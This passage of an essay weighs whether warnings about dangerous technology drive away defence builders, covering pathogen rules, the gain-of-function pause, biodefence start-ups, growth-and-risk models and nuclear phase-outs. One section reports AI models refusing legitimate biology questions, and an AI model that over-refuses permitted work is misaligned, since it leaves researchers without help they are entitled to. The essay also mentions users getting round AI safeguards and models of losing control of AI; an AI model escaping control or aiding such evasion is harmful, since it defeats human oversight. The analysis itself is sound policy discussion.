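The case also shows how building defences can add risk. Researchers who test a vaccine against anthrax need access to anthrax. By the end of 2012, Morse reports, more than 13,000 Americans at over 400 sites had permission to work with the most dangerous germs and toxins. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of misusing that access, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 1.3%, and doubling the number of people would roughly double it. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but whatever the real one is, the risk grows with the number of people who have access. Air filters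 and masks don't have this problem, because most people who make and install them never need to handle a pathogen.

### What the security rules cost

The anthrax letters led to stricter rules as well as money, but regulation had begun after an earlier scare. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, used fake letterhead to open an account with a supplier of microbes, then ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. The supplier sent them, and no law forbade Harris to have them. Congress responded in 1996 with a law on the transfer of dangerous pathogens. After the letters, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a bioterrorism law of 2002 went much further by requiring laboratories to register the pathogens they kept, barring certain people from handling them and making unjustified possession a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

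Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tested how these two laws affected research. They compared scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola, both regulated, from the years before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not regulate, as a control. They counted papers and authors, traced which institutions worked together, and matched the papers to government grants.

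The number of papers on the regulated germs rose markedly after 2002, because funding rose. But each dollar bought much less.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 |

An anthrax paper therefore cost nearly six times as much after the laws as before, and an Ebola paper more than twice as much. *Klebsiella* papers also came to cost about one and a half times as much, so something other than the laws was raising costs too. If it raised costs by the same proportion for all three subjects, the remaining increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

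Those figures still overstate the rules' effect on research. Morse objects that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, and that animal experiments in high-security laboratories had become more expensive. A sudden, large increase in funding can also reduce papers per dollar by itself, since the best projects are usually already funded. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he is not neutral, but his objections are sound.

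The scientists' accounts strongly suggest that the rules slowed their work. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that everyone she spoke to complained about paperwork. Researchers had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, needed about a month to get into the highest-security laboratory. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter the level below for training. Hensley also waited nine months for a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan, though a government has good reason to want such work done quickly.

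Morse says more than one prominent researcher publicly gave up work on the listed pathogens rather than comply with the rules. But Dias and colleagues found that many new authors entered the field after 2002, which did not happen in the *Klebsiella* comparison. More of them also left. Morse suggests these may have been graduate students who changed subject when they finished their degrees. Work spread to more institutions, and Ebola researchers wrote more papers with foreign colleagues, although foreign collaboration shrank in part of the anthrax research.

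Most of this is obstruction, and Casman's proposed remedy was less paperwork. There was also some prohibition, since the law barred whole categories of people, including citizens of countries that the US government says support terrorism. The nearest thing to demoralisation was fear of prosecution. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes the case of Tom Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut who faced prison for keeping anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. His case may well make other scientists less keen to work on anthrax. But they would be afraid of the law, so quieter talk about bioterrorism would not help them unless it led Congress to soften the law.

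In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents, though many worried that breaking a rule by accident would harm their careers. The government later removed some of the burden by reserving the strictest security for the 13 most dangerous agents. The effect of the rules is harder to judge. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but thefts were already rare, and a trained microbiologist can find many of the listed germs in soil or animals.

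### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism an ability it lacked. The disputed kind makes a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters think it helps scientists recognise a dangerous strain before it causes a pandemic, and critics think the research itself could cause one. In 2011 two teams caused alarm by altering bird flu to spread between ferrets, and flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year.

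The longer interruption began in October 2014, when the White House, after several accidents at federal laboratories, stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. It also asked scientists to suspend work already under way. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services replaced it with a review of individual proposals. Francis Collins, who ran the National Institutes of Health, said at the time that the pause had halted 21 projects and that his agency had later exempted 10.

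The pause banned such research, or at least withdrew the money that most of it depends on. The exemptions show that the pause was also too broad for its purpose. Several went to scientists who were trying to infect mice with MERS, which ordinary mice don't catch, so that they could test drugs and vaccines. This defensive work was delayed until officials exempted it.

Nobody seems to have studied this pause as Dias and colleagues studied the earlier laws, so we can't say how much research the country lost or whether young virologists chose other subjects. The scientists at the centre of the dispute still wanted to do the work, and both of the original bird flu teams had American approval to resume by 2019. Shame does not seem to have stopped virologists. Wain-Hobson, who has opposed the research since the beginning, complains that they dismissed the risk of catastrophe for more than a decade,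 and that the American Society for Microbiology still supports such work after the restrictions of 2026.

### Biodefence start-ups and their funders

Fear of AI-designed germs has led people to found at least two companies. One of them, Valthos, announced in October 2025, makes software meant to identify a biological threat quickly and help update medicines against it. Its head, Kathleen McMahon, previously worked at the data company Palantir. Valthos started with $30 million from OpenAI and the venture capital firms Lux Capital and Founders Fund.

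Red Queen Bio followed in November, raising $15 million in a round led by OpenAI. It uses AI to look for likely biological threats and develop treatments before those threats appear. Its founders, Nikolai Eroshenko and the science fiction novelist Hannu Rajaniemi, came from a company that works on messenger RNA, the technology behind some of the Covid vaccines.

These founders heard the warnings and built companies, and investors funded them because of the threat. That is a small counterexample to the first two steps of the discouragement claim. Together the two companies raised $45 million, about 5% of what HHS once promised VaxGen for a single vaccine. We also can't tell from two start-ups how many other people thought about biodefence and decided it was hopeless.

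OpenAI's investment in biodefence gives some support to Huang's argument that money from AI would pay for making it safer, since OpenAI also makes AI more powerful. It gives some support to the other side too, because OpenAI's models are among the reasons people worry about AI-designed germs, and that worry makes a modest investment in biodefence good publicity. The start-ups will eventually need a much larger customer than OpenAI. For most biodefence products that customer is the US government, whose preparedness budget is shrinking.

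### When AI models refuse biologists

Fear of bioweapons has also led AI companies to make their models refuse some biological questions. These refusals obstruct legitimate work much as the paperwork did in 2002. A vaccine designer and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous may both need to ask how it enters a cell.

Refusals by AI models probably hinder experts most, because experts are better able to use the answers. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic asked specialists to try to get dangerous help from their models, the models tended to speed up experts' work and confuse novices. Unfortunately, most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed were also more worried about skilled people than about beginners.

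No AI company seems to have published how often its safeguards refuse working biologists. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a filter against dangerous scientific questions increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points across its ordinary traffic. Most people never ask a chatbot about viruses, so this average doesn't show how much the filter hinders biologists. If one question in a hundred touched on the filtered subjects, and all the extra refusals fell on those, the filter would refuse an additional 38% of them. The true figure is surely lower, since filters also stop some unrelated questions by mistake.

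The companies have responded with trusted access, which lets researchers use a less restricted model after proving who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced such arrangements in 2025 for institutions they had checked. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, has recommended a similar system for specialised biological design tools, in which only verified users could access the riskiest ones. Many of those tools are free to download and have no safeguards, so the companies' refusals don't stop a skilled attacker who uses them instead.

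Trusted access would have been useful in the cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Wain-Hobson notes that all five users tried to hide who they were and get round the safeguards, which he does not think is how a conscientious researcher behaves. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more careful, saying that nobody could tell from the disclosure whether the research belonged to a weapons programme without knowing about the scientist's publications, institution and funding. A trusted-access scheme would collect that information before users got answers.

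The history of the pathogen rules suggests that such schemes could delay honest researchers and still approve an attacker. If a company takes nine months to check a newcomer, she will do her project without the model or not at all, and researchers at small or foreign institutions may wait longest. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker was an experienced government scientist with a good reason to work on anthrax, and any company would have approved him.

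### Attackers also hear warnings

Warnings can reach people who want to use biological weapons, as well as builders and their funders. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his side had noticed such weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said how easy they were to make. A journalist found the memo on a computer in Kabul after the Taliban fled in 2001.

This kind of harm could cancel the benefit of warnings even if every defence builder responds well to them. Suppose public alarm leads a government to build defences that make each attempted attack 20% less likely to succeed, but also raises the number of attempts by 25%. The expected number of successful attacks stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

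The memo is a single document, and Zawahiri may have been making excuses for starting late. Al-Qaeda did set up a small biological programme in Afghanistan, but it produced no usable weapon before the American invasion ended it. Nobody can count how many other people became interested in bioweapons because of something they read, or lost interest when they learned how hard the work would be.

Keeping technical details secret, as Kevin Esvelt did with the weapon he learned about from a language model, is sensible but would not have prevented what Zawahiri describes. By his account, the general claim that biological weapons are easy to make is what caught his attention. People who want money for defences are tempted to make that claim because it makes the threat sound urgent. The practitioners who say such weapons are difficult, unreliable and hard to aim may make funders less generous, but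 they also give would-be attackers a reason to lose interest.

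## Whether less building means more risk

Even if warnings drive builders away, this increases risk only if the things they would have built would have made the world safer on balance. David Deutsch thinks they would have, because a society that stops solving problems eventually meets one it can't survive. Economists have modeled the conditions under which he would be right.

### Growth through a dangerous period

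The best-known model is in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The model starts from the hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It covers only catastrophes that kill everyone or ruin human life just as completely and permanently, so a pandemic that killed 50 million people would not count.

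In the simplest version of their model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. If X is the hazard added up over all future years, the chance that humanity never suffers the catastrophe is e^(−X). If the hazard settles at any fixed level above zero, however low, X is infinite and the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Humanity has a chance of avoiding it only if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough to keep X finite.

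Now suppose that technology moves through the same stages faster, so society spends less time in each one, including the dangerous ones. As an invented example, if a stage with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe lasts 20 years, the total risk during it is 18.2%. At double the speed, the stage lasts 10 years and the total risk is 9.6%. People who lived through the faster version would see the danger arrive sooner and might well blame progress, although their total risk was lower. Stopping halfway through the stage would be the worst choice, because the 1% yearly risk would then continue forever.

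All this assumes that a safer stage lies ahead. To explain why one might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let society spend money on safety and write the hazard as

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where:

- δ is the hazard rate
- A is the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume
- x is the share of that amount it does consume, having given up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a risky process
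- α is how strongly technology raises the hazard (a 1% rise in A raises it by about α%)
- β is how strongly restraint lowers it (a 1% cut in x lowers it by about β%)
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

They assume that β is larger than α, and in their main example α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the hazard doubles. If people keep consuming only what they did before, x is one half, and the hazard is 2 × ¼, or half what it was. Growth therefore lets people lower the hazard without consuming less than before.

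Whether people give up consumption for that safety depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, rich people gain little from consuming more but would lose a great deal by dying, so they give up a growing share of what they could consume. The hazard then rises before it falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard never falls fast enough and catastrophe is certain.

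Their simulation begins in 1949, with technology growing at 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall around 2049, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Even in this model, which favours growth, a sudden leap of ten years in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The hazard figure comes from an earlier report on climate change, and they chose the date of the peak for clarity, so none of this is a forecast.

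In the later, 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Enthusiasts have gone further. In *AI acceleration*, the newsletter Faster, Please! concluded from the 2024 version that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all", and in *Strategy* (2026), the business blog 2PM told executives that risk is "outrun". But the paper's main result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together, so it doesn't cover a slowdown in AI alone.

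Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely by leading to strict regulation sooner. They name Marc Andreessen's manifesto as one that might be read as opposing such restraint.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the model to argue against warnings. The model's planner always knows how large the hazard is, but real governments have to learn about it from somebody. A society that heard no warnings would have little reason to spend on safety, however rich it became. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that if an advanced AI's values are fixed before anyone realises that consumption raises the risk, precautions may never follow.

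### When faster growth raises the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which protection improves with time rather than with technology. That could happen if safety came mainly from treaties and institutions, which take decades to build however fast technology advances. Suppose the hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² over time t. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time, X, is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, protection can't keep up, so X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

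The danger may also come more from discovering technologies than from having them. An experiment with a virus, for example, carries a one-time risk of an accident, whether or not the finished technology is safe. To account for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time in which things can go wrong but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, so total risk X changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). X falls by 29% if ζ is 0.5, stays the same if ζ is 1, and rises by 41% if ζ is 1.5.

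Nobody has measured ζ. It would be 1 if ten experiments carried the same total risk whether laboratories ran them at the same time or one after another, and above 1 if hurried scientists made more mistakes. Safety spending can change the answer, because some protection covers many experiments at once. One system that monitors wastewater for new germs covers any number of laboratories, though each laboratory still needs its own protective equipment. If all the danger comes from discovery, the safest course is to stop completely, the opposite of the first model's conclusion.

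Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about this second kind of danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His standard example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. If each invention had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a black ball (a figure chosen for illustration), a hundred inventions would carry a 9.5% risk of at least one, whether they took ten years or a century.

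Bostrom's hypothesis is that if the urn holds a black ball, civilisation will probably be devastated unless it first becomes much better at policing individuals and making countries cooperate. He discusses very intrusive surveillance as one way to do this, and recognises that it would itself be dangerous. He doesn't claim that the urn holds a black ball, or that people should stop drawing. On his account, frightened inventors make the world safer if they leave a black ball in the urn, but they also leave white balls that might have protected the world.

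Rivalry is a problem for both models. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's paper, objected that governments pay for dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and will do so however rich they are. They would then spend growing wealth on weapons as well as safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar problem among companies. In its model, giving each company more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk that this AI causes a disaster, depending on the size of the market. When the market is above a certain size, companies race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. Jensen Huang's claim that more investment makes AI safer may therefore be true only for some market sizes.

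### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for growth. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about six years of consumption, so running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% and brings an expected loss equivalent to 6%. People should therefore keep running it, but they value life more as they get richer, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

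How long people should run the AI depends on γ. If γ is 1, they should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, having become 57% richer at a 4% risk. If the yearly hazard is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start. Jones says he made up these hazards, and we can conclude little without knowing the real ones.

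In Jones's model, people face no danger until they turn on the AI, so not building it is perfectly safe, and they take the risk because they want the growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that nuclear weapons and engineered germs already exist, so halting technological progress would be dangerous too. Jones makes an exception for AI that cures diseases and cuts death rates. People would then be trading one risk to their lives against another, and could reasonably accept much more danger from AI.

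In an earlier model by Jones (2016), inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth in this model competes with safety for inventors but is not harmful. If so, discouraging people from building capabilities could help defence, provided they switch to defence rather than leave altogether. Several researchers who left AI companies over safety made roughly that switch.

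In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also estimates what society should spend on protection from AI's dangers, including a virus designed with AI that is ten times deadlier than smallpox. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade, and that spending 1% more on prevention would reduce that risk by 0.01%. Since an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, a rough estimate of the right budget is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of national income. His full model usually justifies spending at least 1% a year, about $850 per American, even if nobody cares about future generations.

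Jones finds exceptions when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. So people who think defences are hopeless have a consistent reason not to fund them. But if they are wrong, discouraging effective defence work is a very serious mistake on most of his assumptions.

### Whether AI makes biology more dangerous first

Some people want to build superintelligence quickly so that it can protect humanity from engineered plagues. A forum essay, *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), argues that hurrying would increase the danger for some time. Its author believes nobody today knows enough biology to make a germ that would kill everyone, but that people might learn how within a hundred years. If AI does a century of research in a decade, somebody could have that knowledge by 2036. Models that refuse dangerous questions wouldn't prevent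 this, because general progress in biology would teach people much of what an attacker needs.

The author expects AI to remove the danger only once it controls nearly everything, including what human scientists may do. The sooner AI reaches that point, the less danger there would be from germs, but the less time there would be to make the AI safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner could agree that the hazard will rise before it falls and still prefer to pass through the dangerous period quickly. The essay concedes that biology in 2036 with AI might be no more dangerous than biology in 2126 without it. Its main objection is that officials would have ten years instead of a hundred to notice and respond to each new threat. That matters if protection depends on how many years pass, as in the counterexample above, but much less if AI also speeds up officials' work, as one reader objected in the comments.

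Another commenter pointed to software, where defenders who get a powerful model slightly before attackers do can find and fix weaknesses first. Someone else replied that they doubted biology favours defenders in this way. Someone in the same discussion guessed that governments could already make a world-ending germ if they wanted to. A different objection was that besides speeding AI up or slowing it down, people can steer it towards monitoring and early warning.

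The essay's argument is strongest for extinction. It sets aside whether attack or defence is easier, on the grounds that a capability nobody has can only increase. That reasoning doesn't apply to smaller catastrophes, because their risk is already above zero. Covid killed more than 7 million people, and a pandemic on that scale doesn't require anyone to design a doomsday virus. Better vaccines or cleaner air could reduce that risk while AI improves.

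### Choosing what to build

Vitalik Buterin's plan for defensive technologies follows differential technological development, a principle Bostrom named in 2002. Bostrom wanted people to delay dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones. The principle can work even if nobody can stop a technology permanently, because much of the benefit comes from having the defence first.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) and described three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself. For example, a filter can keep an AI model from explaining how to enhance a virus. A defensive technology, such as an air purifier, limits the harm without changing its source. A substitute brings similar benefits with less danger, such as a harmless virus that carries one protein from a deadly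 virus and that researchers can study instead.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. So even the best-known model used to argue for growth is compatible with discouraging some builders.

Applying the principle takes foresight, and officials who choose which work to favour may choose badly. Warnings would also have to identify the work to favour, and most don't. A vaccine designer who is told only that biology could kill everyone has no sign that her own work is welcome.

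Suppose the chance of catastrophe is h each year until defences are ready, and zero afterwards. If the defences take n years, the total risk is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Effect of warnings | Yearly hazard | Years until defences are ready | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10 | 9.6% |
| Defences delayed | 1% | 15 | 14.0% |
| Defences delayed and dangerous capabilities slowed | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% |
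| Break-even point | 0.67% | 15 | 9.6% |

If discouragement only delays the defences, it raises the risk by almost half. If it also slows dangerous capabilities enough to cut the yearly hazard to 0.6%, people are slightly safer than if nobody had been discouraged. The two effects cancel at a yearly hazard of about 0.67%, because a one-third lower hazard offsets a 50% longer wait.

A smaller reduction in the hazard can offset a shorter delay. If discouragement delayed the defences by only one year, lowering the hazard to 0.91% would keep total risk the same. If warnings instead attracted people to defence work and the defences were ready in eight years, total risk would fall to 7.7% with no change in the hazard.

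Assuming a constant hazard may understate the risk of delay. If the annual hazard instead starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year as AI improves, the total risk is 10.5% when defences take 10 years and 21.5% when they take 15. The extra five years are the most dangerous, so people who expect AI to improve quickly have the most reason to worry about losing defence builders.

### Using the extra time

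In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies similar reasoning to proposals for pacing frontier AI. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use from the danger of training a stronger one. Slowing down prolongs the first and leaves the second unchanged, so it makes people safer only if safety research advances in the meantime.

Gan takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of losing control of AI if companies go at full speed for 18 months. Suppose, for illustration, that half of that hazard comes from models in use. If companies took twice as long and learned nothing about safety, the chance would rise to 87.5%. Warnings that drove away safety researchers as well as capability researchers could raise the risk in this way.

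Gan also describes a much better outcome, in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path some months late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a company that waited a year could repeat the same capability research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the rest for more safety work. In his scenario, a version of this plan cuts the risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

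The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan acknowledges nobody has measured. His 8% figure assumes that the research is just productive enough for the company to stay under a limit on monthly risk and finish no more than a year late. If the research is much less productive, the company can't do both.

### What happened when people stopped building reactors

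None of these models uses data on a feared technology that people stopped building, but such data exist for nuclear power. Nuclear plants emit almost no air pollution while they run, and countries that do without them often burn more coal or gas, so economists can estimate how many people died from the added pollution.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared reactor construction across countries before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. They found that growth slowed sharply after the accident, especially in democracies. They combined estimates of how much a nuclear plant reduces air pollution with estimates of how much pollution shortens lives, and concluded that the slowdown led to the loss of about 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

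If each early death shortened a life by ten years (an assumption made here for scale), the estimate would mean about 32 million deaths. But it relies on a guess about how many reactors countries would otherwise have built. Fear of another Chernobyl can't explain all of the plants that weren't built, because American companies had largely stopped ordering reactors before that accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had also already frightened the public.

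Germany gives a cleaner test because it closed existing reactors. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it shut ten of its 17 reactors by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. They estimated that the additional pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and that the phase-out cost society about $12 billion a year. The 2022 journal version put the cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion, but they still thought it was much larger than the savings from reduced accident risk and nuclear waste.

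In Japan, some of the harm came through higher electricity prices. The country shut all its reactors after Fukushima and imported more fuel, which raised prices more in some regions than in others. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, compared those regions and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28% of the population. *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), by Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, found further deaths on very hot days, when people followed official requests to use less air conditioning.

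Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. The evacuation killed far more people, many of them elderly. Keeping the other reactors open would probably have prevented most of the deaths in cold homes, but not those from the evacuation.

These studies support part of step three, that when people are afraid of a technology and don't build it, others can die. They are much weaker evidence for the steps about morale. The fear followed real accidents, and it stopped reactors mostly through politics and law. Germany's parliament voted for the closures, and Japanese reactors could restart only with approval under new safety rules and, usually, the consent of local politicians. A shortage of willing engineers did not close the reactors, though some students may have avoided nuclear engineering afterwards.

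The deaths also came from polluted air and unheated rooms, not from the nuclear disaster people feared. Closing a reactor makes an accident at that reactor less likely. The closest equivalent in AI would be a slowdown that delayed new medicines, which could kill many people without making an engineered pandemic more likely. Air filters and pathogen detectors are different, because the pandemic they were meant to stop will kill more people if nobody builds them.
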